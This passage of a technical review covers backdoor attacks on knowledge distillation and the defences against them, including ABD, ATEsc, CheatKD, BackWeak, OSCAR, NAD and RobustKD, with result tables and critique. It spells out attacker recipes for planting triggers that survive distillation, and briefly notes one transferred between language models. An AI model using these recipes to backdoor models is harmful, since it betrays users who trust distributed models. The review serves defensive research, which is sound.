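With ZSKT and CMI, the defence adds a term that rewards the generator for images whose predictions change after shuffling. With ready-made images such as the patches, it gives suspicious images less weight in the student's loss.

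Not every random shuffle works, so the defence checks each one on a batch of substitute images and accepts it if more than 2% of the images score at least three standard deviations below the mean. It stops after eight failed attempts. In the researchers' tests, about 22% of shuffles passed, so if attempts are independent, all eight would fail about one time in seven.

The second part, Self-Retrospection, is a fallback near the end of training. It searches for one small pattern δ that changes the student's answers as much as possible when added to many images, and trains the student to ignore it:

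min over θ, max over δ: (1/n) · Σᵢ KL(q(xᵢ) ‖ q(xᵢ + δ))

θ stands for the student's weights and n is the number of images. If the student has learned a backdoor, the trigger should be among the most disruptive patterns.

| Distillation method | Backdoor | ASR without → with ABD | Clean accuracy without → with ABD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSKT | Trojan, watermark | 93.9% → 22.5% | 82.7% → 78.2% |
| ZSKT | BadNets, grid | 96.9% → 0.7% | 71.9% → 68.3% |
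| CMI | Trojan, watermark | 99.0% → 8.0% | 89.1% → 79.8% |
| CMI | BadNets, square | 95.9% → 6.0% | 88.3% → 83.2% |
| Patches | Trojan, watermark | 100% → 21.8% | 82.3% → 62.3% |
| Patches | BadNets, grid | 99.6% → 14.5% | 79.8% → 78.2% |

Each part of the defence handles at least one backdoor badly. In a test with ZSKT that skipped the check on shuffles, shuffling alone cut the success rate of the BadNets grid to 0.3% but left the Trojan watermark at 57.0%. Self-Retrospection alone left the watermark at 44.1% and the grid at 76.2%. The researchers attribute the 76.2% to the search finding a pattern more disruptive than the trigger, so that the student unlearns the wrong pattern. The full defence with ZSKT did worst against the 3×3 Trojan square, at 33.3%.

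Across all ten backdoors, ABD lowered the ZSKT students' clean accuracy by about six points on average, from 78.3% to 72.3%. A user accepts this loss without knowing whether the student has a backdoor. The student whose teacher had the L2-invisible pattern lost 11.3 points, although the backdoor hadn't transferred to it. The control students, distilled on 10,000 clean images, averaged 75.5%, so anyone who can obtain that many clean images would do better to use them, at least against these ten backdoors.

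### A teacher that defeats the defence

The 2023 teachers learned their backdoors the usual way, from poisoned data. Hong, Chen and colleagues let the attacker control the training objective too. Their teachers still learn to assign the target label to triggered images, but an added term pushes the outputs and internal features for these images as far as possible from those for clean images. This is a version of non-transferable learning, which was designed to make a model useless outside its intended domain.

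The larger gap lets the generator find more disagreement. The researchers tested four teacher backdoors with three generator-based distillation methods, CMI, DFQ and NAYER. The average ASR was at least 99.9% in 11 of the 12 combinations. Sig, which had not transferred at all through ZSKT in 2023, reached that level with all three methods.

Some of these figures overstate the attack's success. In four combinations, the student's clean accuracy was 10.0%, which is what a ten-class model scores if it gives the same answer every time. Since the ASR was 100%, that answer must be the target class, so these students are broken and have no hidden backdoor. Students such as NAYER's with the Blend trigger, which had 70.6% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%, are more convincing. Its teacher was 90.5% accurate, so a user with some real images to test on could still see the damage.

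ABD failed against these teachers. The table shows students distilled with CMI.

| Defence | Blend: ASR | Blend: accuracy | Sig: ASR | Sig: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 50.5% | 100% | 46.0% |
| ABD, shuffling only | 99.8% | 37.5% | 100% | 34.8% |
| ABD, both parts | 98.1% | 16.4% | 100% | 37.8% |
| ATEsc | 19.0% | 59.7% | 32.2% | 46.9% |

Shuffling may fail because the new objective separates triggered images across a whole layer's features, so the backdoor no longer depends on a few channels.

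Hong, Chen and colleagues propose a defence, ATEsc, that relies on triggered images lying far from the boundaries between classes, where a small perturbation rarely changes the teacher's prediction. ATEsc perturbs every synthetic image with PGD. If the prediction changes, the student learns from the image as usual. If it doesn't, ATEsc treats the image as trigger-like and trains the student to give a different answer from the teacher's.

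Most of the reduction in ASR comes from the second step. With the filter alone, the ASR stayed at 96.5% or more in 11 of the 12 combinations, probably because the filter misses some images with a faint version of the trigger. With both steps, the average ASR ranged from 2.2% to 68.5%, and in several combinations it varied so much between runs that the defence must have worked in some and failed in others. Clean accuracy was between 47% and 78%. Teachers with conventional backdoors are also more robust to perturbation on triggered images than on clean ones, though the difference is smaller, so ATEsc might help there too. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to train the teacher to be sensitive to perturbation on triggered images.

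Both shuffling and PGD require the teacher's weights. *ZOPGA-KD* (2026) describes data-free distillation that estimates the generator's gradients from the teacher's outputs alone, so it also works on models behind an API. Users of such a teacher can't shuffle its channels, but they could still run Self-Retrospection, which examines only the student, or estimate PGD's gradients with many more queries.

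The attack in *Model Pirating and Backdoor Injection Attacks in Data-Free Setting* (2026) uses synthetic samples to copy someone else's model and add a backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need training data either. Lee and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Wang and Zhao have built backdoors that reach student models through clean images, so the 2023 control result no longer holds for every backdoor.

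A user could also inspect the teacher before distilling it. *DISTIL* (2025) reconstructs possible triggers without any data by using the suspect classifier to guide an image generator. The user could test the student with any trigger found this way as well.

### Condensed datasets from a stranger

Synthetic images can also come ready-made, in the condensed sets that dataset distillation produces. A user who downloads such a set has to trust whoever made it. Early attacks added a fixed trigger to the original data before compression, but compression tended to degrade the trigger. According to *SNEAKDOOR* (2026), a later attack called Doorping preserved the trigger better by adjusting it during compression.

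These attackers needed the original data. *Poisoned Distillation* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement, so anyone who obtains a condensed set can alter it and pass it on. *Dark Distillation* (2025), an earlier account of the method, explains how a backdoor planted in synthetic images can work on real photographs. The attacker first reconstructs an archetype for each class, an image whose deep features resemble those of real examples, and then uses the archetypes to embed the trigger. An additional loss keeps the training trajectory on the altered set close to the original one, so the set remains useful.

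Inspecting the images could sometimes reveal earlier attacks, which left unnatural patterns in the condensed images or the triggered test images, according to *InkDrop* (2026). That paper proposes an attack designed to leave no such patterns. The survey *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation* (2025) reports that the relax-trigger attack remained effective against eight automatic defences.

These attacks target models that train directly on the condensed images and their labels. If a user instead has a clean teacher relabel the images, the teacher's labels should contradict the false ones, as they do for ordinary poisoned photographs. Relabeling would offer less protection if the teacher also misclassified the altered images.

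## Backdoors placed in the features that the student copies

A backdoor can reach the student through feature distillation even when the user distils on clean, trusted photographs instead of synthetic images or condensed sets. In feature distillation, the student copies the teacher's internal activations, or features, and an attacker who trains the teacher can tie the trigger to some of them.

### Hundreds of numbers instead of ten

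Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, define the loss for feature distillation as a distance between transformed features. With the squared distance, a common choice, the loss for an image x is

L = ‖Tₛ(Fₛ(x)) − Tₜ(Fₜ(x))‖²

Fₜ(x) and Fₛ(x) are the activations of a chosen layer in the teacher and the student. Tₜ and Tₛ are small transformations that bring them to the same shape. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences over all positions. Users often match several layers at once and add the ordinary loss on the labels.

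This loss gives the student much more information than the teacher's outputs do. A ResNet-34, for example, summarises each image in 512 numbers, which its last layer combines into logits. CIFAR-10 has only ten logits, so the 512 numbers can change in at least 502 independent directions without changing the logits. A student that matches only outputs learns nothing about those directions, whereas feature matching penalises any difference from the teacher along them.

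An attacker needs a direction that affects the logits, but in earlier layers, that effect can be limited to large activations. Suppose a neuron's activation a lies between 0 and 1 on clean images, and a later neuron computes max(0, a − 2). On clean images the later neuron outputs 0, so a has no effect on the teacher's answers. If the trigger raises a to 5, the later neuron outputs 3 and can push the teacher towards the target. A student that copies the earlier layer on clean images still learns to compute a.

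For the backdoor to work, the student also has to link a large a to the target. It may learn this link if it also copies later layers or reuses the teacher's last layer. Clean images have to activate the neuron at least a little, though this activation doesn't have to affect the teacher's output. If a is always exactly 0 on clean images, the student can match it perfectly by always outputting 0, and the trigger will do nothing.

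The feature loss also has no softmax. At low temperature, a softmax can weaken a backdoor in the output by making small differences between unlikely classes nearly vanish. Trusted labels can weaken such a backdoor too, but they specify only what the student should answer, so they put little direct pressure on features that don't change the answer on clean images.

### Holding chosen neurons at a fixed value

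*Like Teacher, Like Pupil* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack on feature distillation. According to *Breaking PEFT Limitations* (2024), the attack encodes the backdoor in the neuron activations of specific layers. Wang and Zhao list it among attacks that assume the attacker fully controls the teacher's architecture, data and training.

*CheatKD* (Jinyin Chen, Xiao Li and colleagues, 2024) shares four authors with that paper and uses the same general idea. The attacker picks some neurons in a layer that users are likely to copy and starts with a random trigger. While training the teacher, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the trigger to drive these neurons' activations towards a fixed value. Every image with the trigger then produces roughly the same activations in these neurons, whatever else it shows. This probably makes the backdoor easier to copy, because the student has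 to reproduce only one pattern of activations.

The attacker doesn't take part in the distillation, so they have to guess which layers the user will match. This may not be very hard, since networks such as ResNet consist of a few groups of similar layers, and the end of each group is a natural place to compare teacher and student.

*CheatKD* reports an average attack success rate (ASR) of 85.7% over four datasets and six pairs of teacher and student. Chen, Zhao and colleagues list twelve results for the same attack that also average 85.7%, so they probably come from the same experiments. The same researchers also tested two older attacks. The latent backdoor attack, designed for transfer learning, adjusts the trigger and the teacher's training so that the middle-layer features of triggered images resemble those of clean ones. The hidden trigger attack optimises poisoned images so that their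 features lie close to the target class.

| Attack | Lowest student ASR | Highest | Average of twelve results |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheatKD | 54.9% | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| Latent backdoor | 49.6% | 80.3% | 71.1% |
| Hidden trigger | 6.3% | 23.9% | 18.3% |

CheatKD's average ASR combines very different results from four datasets. Every student had an ASR of at least 93% on two of them, but the ASR was 76% to 82% on the third and about 55% on the fourth. Compression didn't stop the attack. A student with only 12% of its teacher's parameters still had an ASR of 96.1% on one of the datasets.

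The two attacks that tie the trigger to the teacher's features during training did far better than the one that works through poisoned images. This fits the idea that the student copies the backdoor along with the features. But the comparison includes no students of clean teachers, so it doesn't show how much of the ASR comes from the teacher. A trigger optimised to control neurons in one network might also fool another network that has no backdoor.

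Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tried the attack under more realistic conditions. They uploaded a teacher with a latent backdoor to Hugging Face, downloaded it from a second account, and compressed it with feature distillation. The trigger still worked on the student.

Feature matching can also transfer a backdoor between language models. In *Breaking PEFT Limitations*, the attacker performs the distillation, using a small poisoned model as the teacher and a large model as the student, and aligns their features to make the attack more effective.

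### BackWeak: a faint trigger and small training steps

Wang and Zhao's attack, BackWeak, works with all three kinds of distillation, but part of it is designed to put the backdoor into the features. It needs no surrogate student and has four steps:

1. Train a clean teacher in the usual way.
2. Compute a faint pattern that slightly raises the probability of the target when added to an image. This is the trigger.
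3. Add the trigger to some of the training images, typically 30% of them, and give those images the target label.
4. Freeze the teacher's last layer and fine-tune the rest at about a hundredth of the original learning rate.

The second step is unusual because the attacker deliberately keeps the trigger weak. The algorithm adjusts the trigger δ to reduce two losses, which it averages over the training images:

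L_push = −[log pₜ(x + δ) − log pₜ(x)]

L_margin = max(0, maxⱼ≠ᵧ v′ⱼ − v′ᵧ − μ)

Here pₜ is the clean teacher's probability for the target, v′ are its logits for the image with the trigger, and y is the correct class. The first loss falls as the target's probability rises. If the trigger raises that probability from 0.1% to 2%, the loss falls by log 20, or about 3, although the teacher will usually still give the right answer. The second loss penalises triggered images on which a wrong class's logit exceeds the correct class's by more than μ.

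The algorithm uses the first loss only while the trigger makes the clean teacher predict the target on less than a set share of images, 5% in the strictest setting. Above that share, it uses only the second loss. In the main tests, the trigger could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which makes the pattern nearly invisible.

Freezing the last layer in step 4 forces the teacher to learn the backdoor by changing its features. Otherwise, the teacher could learn part of the backdoor by changing how the last layer maps existing features to outputs. The small learning rate is meant to mix the backdoor with the teacher's normal task.

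The teachers' clean accuracy offers some indirect support for this, because a backdoor that shares features with the normal task should interfere with that task more. Clean accuracy was 87.2% at a learning rate of 0.0001, where the backdoor transferred, and 89.5% at 0.001, where the backdoor hardly transferred.

During fine-tuning, the attacker also randomly transforms the trigger in every epoch so that the teacher doesn't memorise one exact arrangement of pixels. On the 50-class ImageNet subset, leaving out these transformations cut the ASR of students trained with output distillation from 72.6% to 27.6%.

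The attacker doesn't need the user's data or any knowledge of the student. Wang and Zhao split each training set into two halves, implanted the backdoor with one and distilled on the other. Students distilled on CINIC-10 from a CIFAR-10 teacher had higher attack success rates than those distilled on CIFAR-10, although their clean accuracy was lower.

### What reached the students

The table gives the ASR of Wang and Zhao's students. Every teacher had an ASR of at least 99.8%.

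| Dataset and teacher | Student | Output distillation | Feature distillation | Relation distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | MobileNet | 97.5% | 99.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | ShuffleNet | 93.1% | 89.1% | 60.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | DenseNet | 99.2% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | MobileNet | 99.3% | 90.2% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | ShuffleNet | 98.9% | 53.5% | 99.6% |
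| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | DenseNet | 99.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-10, RegNet | MobileNet | 96.6% | 96.8% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, RegNet | ShuffleNet | 94.4% | 65.4% | 57.2% |
| CIFAR-10, RegNet | DenseNet | 98.1% | 99.9% | 96.0% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-34 | MobileNet | 81.4% | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-34 | ShuffleNet | 69.7% | 98.5% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet-50, ResNet-34 | DenseNet | 75.9% | 91.9% | 94.6% |

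Most of these figures are high, and the four lowest are all for ShuffleNet students on CIFAR-10. But ShuffleNet has the highest ASR of the three students under feature distillation on ImageNet-50, so it isn't generally resistant.

The students' clean accuracy helps to explain this. Under feature distillation, the more accurate student had the higher ASR in every comparison between students of the same teacher. With the VGG-16 teacher, for example, ShuffleNet was the least accurate of the three students (81.3%) and DenseNet the most (86.2%), while on ImageNet-50 ShuffleNet was the most accurate (69.3%) and DenseNet the least (62.6%). A student that copies the features well seems to get more of both the teacher's accuracy and its backdoor. However, with the VGG-16 teacher, MobileNet was only 0.6 points more accurate than ShuffleNet but had an ASR 37 points higher, so accuracy can't be the whole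 explanation.

Feature distillation gave a higher attack success rate than output distillation for only four of the nine pairs on CIFAR-10, but for all three students on ImageNet-50, by 16 to 29 points. One likely reason for the higher rates is that Wang and Zhao gave the trusted labels half the weight in output distillation. The feature method they chose reuses the teacher's last layer in the student and normally trains the other layers on the feature loss alone, so no labels counteract the teacher's influence.

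This feature method also produced less accurate students, even with a clean teacher. Their accuracy on ImageNet-50 was 65% to 71%, compared with 75% to 77% for output distillation. A user who tried both would have picked output distillation, which Wang and Zhao describe as popular because it is simple and stable. Mansourian and colleagues' survey ranks feature-based methods among the best performers, so other feature methods may well appeal more to users, but these results don't show how much of the backdoor those methods would transfer.

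Freezing the last layer had a fairly small effect. For the ResNet-34 teacher and MobileNet student, it raised the ASR under feature distillation from 93.67% to 98.67%. Wang and Zhao also saw a benefit with a VGG-16 teacher, and conclude that freezing embeds the backdoor more effectively in the features. That is plausible, because a larger change in the features should better survive imperfect copying. But the attack clearly works without freezing, and five points is small compared with how much other results vary. On ImageNet-50, for example, the ASR under output distillation was 72.6% with the faintest trigger, 42.8% with one twice as strong and 67.4% with one four times as strong.

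Temperature made a much bigger difference. With output distillation on CIFAR-10, the ASR was 97.4% at a temperature of 5 and 96.0% at 3, but only 21.1% at 1. This is good evidence that the small probabilities of unlikely classes carry the backdoor, since they barely affect the loss at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature from 5 to 1 reduced the student's clean accuracy by only 0.7 points, so it could be a practical way to get considerable protection when using output distillation. This defense isn't available for feature matching, because the feature loss has no temperature.

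### A plain white patch

The optimised trigger makes BackWeak hard to see, but the attack also works without it. Wang and Zhao repeated the procedure with a 5×5 white patch, much like the BadNets trigger. The students' ASR was 75.3% under output distillation, 87.5% under feature distillation and 91.4% under relation distillation.

This is perhaps their most important result, because it suggests that whether an artificial trigger survives depends at least as much on how the attacker trains the teacher as on what the trigger looks like. That contradicts a common assumption. Lee and colleagues write that artificial patterns missing from the clean distillation data are "inevitably erased", which was true of the established attacks they tested.

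It is less clear how a student learns to react to a white patch it has never seen. Clean photographs contain many small bright areas, such as headlights or sky between branches. If gentle fine-tuning makes the teacher treat these areas as very weak evidence for the target, the student could copy that tendency and react strongly to the full patch. This would resemble how single common words carry part of De Muri and colleagues' composite trigger. One could test this explanation by checking whether the teacher's probability for the target rises slightly on clean images with bright spots.

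### Triggers that fool models without a backdoor

A high ASR doesn't prove that the student has a backdoor. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues discovered that a single pattern can make a trained classifier misclassify most images, even if nobody has tampered with it. Such a pattern is a universal adversarial perturbation. A pattern v qualifies if it is small and

Pr[k(x + v) ≠ k(x)] ≥ 1 − ε

where k(x) is the class the model predicts and ε is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. The perturbations that Ma and colleagues computed with PGD differ in that each fits one particular image. A universal perturbation works on nearly all images, and often on networks with other architectures as well.

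Attackers who optimise a trigger to produce the target class can accidentally find a pattern that works even on a student without a backdoor. Wang and Zhao check for this with a "trigger only" control. They distil a student from a clean teacher by the same method, add the trigger to the test images, and measure how often the student predicts the target class. Only the ASR above this level can be attributed to the malicious teacher.

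They also measure how much adding the trigger to the same images raises the share of target predictions, and count a trigger as weak if it raises that share by at most about 10 percentage points on a clean model.

The table shows the control for MobileNet students under output distillation. ADBA is the attack that trains the teacher alongside a surrogate student.

| Attack and dataset | ASR, clean teacher | ASR, backdoored teacher | Clean accuracy, backdoored teacher |
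|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA, CIFAR-10 | 95.6% | 91.6% | 80.3% |
| BackWeak, CIFAR-10 | 3.7% | 97.5% | 89.8% |
| ADBA, ImageNet-50 | 0.8% | 62.0% | 52.0% |
| BackWeak, ImageNet-50 | 2.5% | 81.4% | 75.7% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger works slightly better on the student of a clean teacher than on the student of a backdoored one. It also fools the clean ResNet-34 teacher 94.4% of the time. An attacker with this trigger gains nothing by publishing a malicious model, since users of a clean model would be just as vulnerable. BackWeak's trigger has almost no effect without the malicious teacher, so nearly all of its attack success rate comes from the backdoor.

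### How far the criticism reaches

The CIFAR-10 results strongly support Wang and Zhao's criticism of attacks with surrogate students, but ADBA's results on ImageNet-50 don't fit it. On that dataset, the trigger fools clean models only about 1% of the time, so it isn't a universal perturbation, and the students' higher attack success rate must come from the teacher.

ADBA's backdoor worked poorly on ImageNet-50. The trigger raised the MobileNet student's rate of target predictions by only 17.8 points, which implies that the student also predicted the target on roughly 44% of images without the trigger. Its teacher's accuracy on clean images was just 27.3%, compared with 74.1% for a teacher without a backdoor. Both models perform so badly on ordinary images that any user would notice.

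In Wang and Zhao's reproduction, ADBA lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90.6% to 73.8% even on CIFAR-10, which raises doubts about how well they reproduced the attack. They trained it on half the data and chose the settings themselves, so ADBA may work better than it did in these tests.

Wang and Zhao also weakened ADBA's trigger on CIFAR-10 by increasing the penalty on its size. As the trigger's effect on the clean teacher fell from 85 points to 55, the MobileNet student's ASR fell from 91.6% to 76.2%. At the highest penalty, the trigger had no effect on the clean teacher and the student's ASR was 6.7%, but the malicious teacher's ASR was only 8.1%, so there was hardly any backdoor for the student to inherit. The results at milder penalties are therefore better evidence that ADBA depends on an adversarial trigger, although Wang and Zhao take the result at the highest penalty as a clear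 demonstration of this.

Wang and Zhao then examined SCAR, an attack by Chen, Li and colleagues whose backdoor is inactive in the teacher but active in its students. SCAR is slow to run, taking 20.75 hours on a high-end graphics card for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They built a simpler version, OSCAR, which trains the teacher without a surrogate student. OSCAR first optimises a trigger to make a clean teacher and a clean student misclassify inputs, then trains a new teacher to ignore that trigger.

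| Limit on the trigger's strength | Rise in target predictions, clean teacher | OSCAR teacher's ASR | OSCAR student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 14.4 points | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| 16/255 | 69.7 points | 1.4% | 32.5% |
| 24/255 | 88.0 points | 1.5% | 61.2% |
| 32/255 | 89.8 points | 1.5% | 87.1% |

Like SCAR, OSCAR produces a teacher that seems safe but yields a vulnerable student, and it does so without simulating distillation. The student becomes vulnerable only when the trigger already makes clean models misclassify inputs. With BackWeak's weak trigger, the student's attack success rate was about 2%.

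The simplest explanation is that the OSCAR teacher has learned a special resistance to the trigger and passes on little of it, which leaves the student about as vulnerable as an ordinary model. At 16/255 the student seems to have inherited some of the resistance, since the trigger worked on it less often than on the clean teacher. An attacker who uses OSCAR therefore gets a teacher that passes a test with the trigger, but its students are no easier to attack than students of a clean teacher. OSCAR leaves out the surrogate, the part of SCAR that was meant to make students easier to attack, so adversarial triggers are enough to explain SCAR's results, though the surrogate may still add something.

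BackWeak also has this problem to some extent. In the RegNet tests, the trigger alone made a clean DenseNet student predict the target 13.1% of the time, slightly over the limit for a weak trigger. When Wang and Zhao relaxed the limits on the trigger's adversarial strength, its effect on a clean ImageNet-50 teacher rose from 6.7 points to 21.3, while the student's ASR under output distillation rose from 42.8% to 88.8%, an increase about three times as large. A moderately adversarial trigger apparently helps a real backdoor transfer, so backdoors and adversarial perturbations are less distinct than the criticism implies.

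CheatKD needs the same control. If its trigger had little effect on a student distilled from a clean teacher, that would be convincing evidence that feature distillation had transferred the backdoor.

A universal perturbation can fool models that nobody has tampered with, but Wang and Zhao argue that an attacker still has reason to use a backdoor, because a perturbation that works on unknown students and survives changes in lighting, distance and camera angle is very hard to compute. A backdoor's trigger can be a simple sticker, as in Gu and colleagues' test with a Post-it note on a stop sign. It isn't yet known whether such a sticker would still fool a distilled student outside the laboratory. Wang and Zhao describe physical attacks on distilled models as unexplored, and they tested their white patch only on digital images.

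## Defences that repair or filter internal features

Feature matching can also remove a backdoor. The student copies its teacher's internal features, so a user who supplies a cleaner teacher, or cleans the features first, can pass on the useful knowledge without the backdoor. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) repairs the suspect teacher before distillation, while RobustKD cleans the teacher's features during distillation.

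### Repairing a model with a copy of itself

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, designed NAD for a user who has a suspect model and a small set of clean, labelled images. It works as follows:

1. Copy the suspect model and fine-tune the copy on the clean images for ten epochs. This weakens the backdoor but often leaves much of it in place.
2. Run the clean images through both models and compute an attention map after each group of layers.
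3. Train the suspect model to classify the images correctly and to match the copy's attention maps. The copy itself no longer changes.
4. Stop after a few epochs, once accuracy on held-out clean images levels off.

NAD uses a fine-tuned copy of the suspect model as the teacher and the suspect model itself as the student. The user can then distil the repaired model in the usual way.

An attention map shows where in the image a layer responds most strongly. (It has nothing to do with the attention mechanism in transformers.) The version that worked best is

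A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

Fᵢ is the grid of activations in channel i. Adding up the squares over all channels leaves one number for each position in the image. Squaring favours strong activations, so one channel with an activation of 10 counts as much as a hundred channels with an activation of 1. The full loss is

L = CE(y, q) + β · Σₗ ‖Â(Sₗ) − Â(Cₗ)‖

Sₗ and Cₗ are the feature maps of the suspect model and the copy after layer group l. A hat means the map is rescaled to length 1, and β sets the weight of the alignment.

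Li and colleagues tested NAD on six backdoors, using 5% of the clean training data. The average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.0% to 7.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. Fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy by about as much but left an average ASR of 37.4%, and fine-pruning left an ASR of 67.0%. With 1% of the clean training data, NAD's average ASR was 35.9%.

### Why attention maps worked and raw features did not

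Li and colleagues also tried matching raw features instead of attention maps. Against BadNets, this left the attack success rate at 98.4%, compared with 3.8% for attention maps. Fine-tuning alone had reduced it to 17.2%, so matching the fine-tuned model's raw features was worse than no matching at all. Clean images barely activate the neurons that respond to the trigger, so the two models' raw features on clean images may hardly differ in those neurons.

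Li and colleagues argue that attention maps give these neurons a training signal even when clean images don't activate them. This can't be quite right for the squared map, because the slope of |Fᵢ|² is 2Fᵢ, which is zero for an inactive neuron. The training record suggests that the alignment instead works by disrupting much of the network, which then relearns its task from images without the trigger. In one BadNets test, clean accuracy dropped from 85.9% to 47.3% in the first epoch and recovered to 81.6% by the fifth.

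*NT-ML* (Huo and Wolter, 2025) retested NAD on ResNet-18 with the same share of clean data and found it less reliable. On CIFAR-10, Turner and colleagues' label-consistent attack kept an ASR of 44.9%, compared with 9.2% in Li and colleagues' tests. On traffic signs, an attack that slightly coarsens an image's colours kept an ASR of 63.9%. Part of the difference may come from β, which Li and colleagues set separately for each attack. A user who doesn't know the attack can't do this. Li and colleagues advise raising β until clean accuracy becomes unacceptable, but this doesn't directly show whether the backdoor is gone.

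Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, also criticised Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) for leaving a noticeable attack success rate and lowering accuracy. Their method aligns both the attention maps and the relationships between them. They report a lower attack success rate than NAD's on six attacks and up to 3.23% better accuracy.

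### NAD against BackWeak

Wang and Zhao applied NAD to their own BackWeak teachers and then distilled them with soft labels on CIFAR-10. The arrows in the table show the change from no defence to NAD.

| Teacher | Teacher's ASR | Student's ASR | ASR, student of a clean teacher | Teacher's clean accuracy | Student's clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 100.0% → 5.8% | 97.5% → 3.3% | 3.7% | 88.0% → 70.7% | 89.8% → 85.7% |
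| VGG-16 | 99.9% → 5.8% | 99.3% → 3.2% | 3.4% | 86.1% → 77.1% | 88.9% → 86.3% |
| RegNet | 99.9% → 11.1% | 96.6% → 9.8% | 11.9% | 87.3% → 63.0% | 89.3% → 83.9% |

The repair removed any backdoor effect measurable by attack success rate (ASR). In all three cases, the trigger worked slightly less often on the student than on one distilled from a clean teacher.

Wang and Zhao explain that BackWeak depends on small shifts in the teacher's answers to clean images, and that fine-tuning and feature alignment easily erase these shifts. That makes sense, but they didn't test fine-tuning alone, so the alignment may not have been necessary.

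The teachers lost 9 to 24 points of accuracy, much more than in Li and colleagues' tests. BackWeak may mix the backdoor with the normal task, in which case removing the backdoor should also damage normal accuracy. Or NAD may have been too strong for these networks. Applying NAD to a clean ResNet-34 would show which explanation is right, but Wang and Zhao don't report such a test.

The students recovered most of the lost accuracy because half of their training loss came from trusted labels, so the repaired teacher may not have helped them. In another test, Wang and Zhao distilled an unrepaired ResNet-34 teacher with the distillation weight λ at 0.1, so that the student learned almost entirely from the labels. That student was 90.1% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the repaired teacher's student. A user with 25,000 labelled images, as in these experiments, would probably do better to train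 the small model on the labels alone. Repair makes more sense for a user with few labels, but Wang and Zhao didn't test that case.

### Why SCALE-UP misses BackWeak

The SCALE-UP detector checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It multiplies an image's pixel values by larger and larger factors and measures the model's confidence in its prediction. An ordinary photograph washes out to white, so confidence falls. A white square used as a trigger looks the same after multiplication, so a model that relies on it stays confident, and SCALE-UP flags the image.

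Wang and Zhao ran this test on BackWeak models of all three designs. Confidence fell in much the same way for triggered and clean images, so the detector couldn't tell them apart. This is probably because BackWeak's trigger changes each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, so the faint pattern washes out along with the photograph. BackWeak also works with a plain white patch, which SCALE-UP might well catch, but Wang and Zhao don't report testing SCALE-UP on that version.

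### RobustKD: cleaning features during distillation

NAD returns a model of the same size, so the user still has to distil it to get a smaller one. Chen, Zhao and colleagues, some of whom also wrote *Like Teacher, Like Pupil*, wanted to compress the model and remove the backdoor in one process. They first observed that, on 100 CIFAR-100 images, the features of three backdoored models had at least 30% higher variance than those of a clean model, perhaps because a backdoored model concentrates on one small region of the image.

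RobustKD adds a mask to the teacher's features F at each layer that the student will copy:

F′ = F + m · p

Here p is an array of the same size as F, which starts out as the average features over a number of clean images, and m controls the strength of the mask. The method then adjusts the mask to lower

L = CE(y, B(F′)) + Var(F′)

B is the teacher's last layer and y is the correct label. The first term keeps the cleaned features useful for classification, and the second reduces their variance. The student then matches F′ instead of F.

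The researchers tested RobustKD against *CheatKD*, which specifically targets feature distillation, and against the latent backdoor attack, which does not. The table compares results for ordinary feature distillation and RobustKD, averaged over two or four teacher-student pairs. The networks were versions of WideResNet, ResNet and PyramidNet.

| Dataset | CheatKD: ASR | Latent backdoor: ASR | Clean accuracy under CheatKD |
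|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 93.0% → 6.7% | 76.9% → 4.1% | 80.9% → 78.0% |
| GTSRB | 94.1% → 6.4% | 74.7% → 5.1% | 100.0% → 98.0% |
| Flower-17 | 79.1% → 7.3% | 75.3% → 3.3% | 93.0% → 88.1% |
| ImageNet | 54.4% → 7.7% | 49.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 81.9% |

The reduction is large and consistent, but Chen, Zhao and colleagues are wrong that the attack success rate was below 10% in all cases. It reached 10.5% for one CIFAR-100 student in this comparison. In a separate test with students that closely resembled their teacher, CheatKD still had success rates of 10.9% and 13.3%.

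Some of the accuracy figures are hard to believe. Four students classified all 12,630 GTSRB test signs correctly, although their teachers did not. On ImageNet, a student with about six million parameters scored over 84%, while the much larger ResNet-50 teacher in Lee and colleagues' tests scored 76.7%. The student's score may count an answer as correct if the right class is among its top five predictions.

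A more serious problem is that RobustKD chooses m using the student's ASR, which a real user can't measure without knowing the trigger. The published algorithm checks ASR after every round to decide when the mask is good enough. However, the result doesn't depend heavily on m. RobustKD removed at least 70% of the backdoor at every value the researchers tried, so a user could fix m in advance and accept a somewhat worse result.

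It is also unclear why the method works. If p is the same for every image, as its calculation from average features suggests, adding it doesn't change the difference between a triggered and a clean image at that layer. The variance term may not be essential either. With the classification term alone, only 2% of the backdoor remained in the best result. The variance term alone gave a stronger defence, but accuracy typically fell by about six points. The number of layers cleaned clearly did matter. When RobustKD cleaned only the last layer, as much as 69% of the backdoor remained in one setting, whereas cleaning every copied layer gave the results in the table.

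Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that RobustKD doesn't carry over to output or relation distillation. They suggest adding the matching losses for those methods, but haven't tested the idea.

### Two flawed models that correct each other

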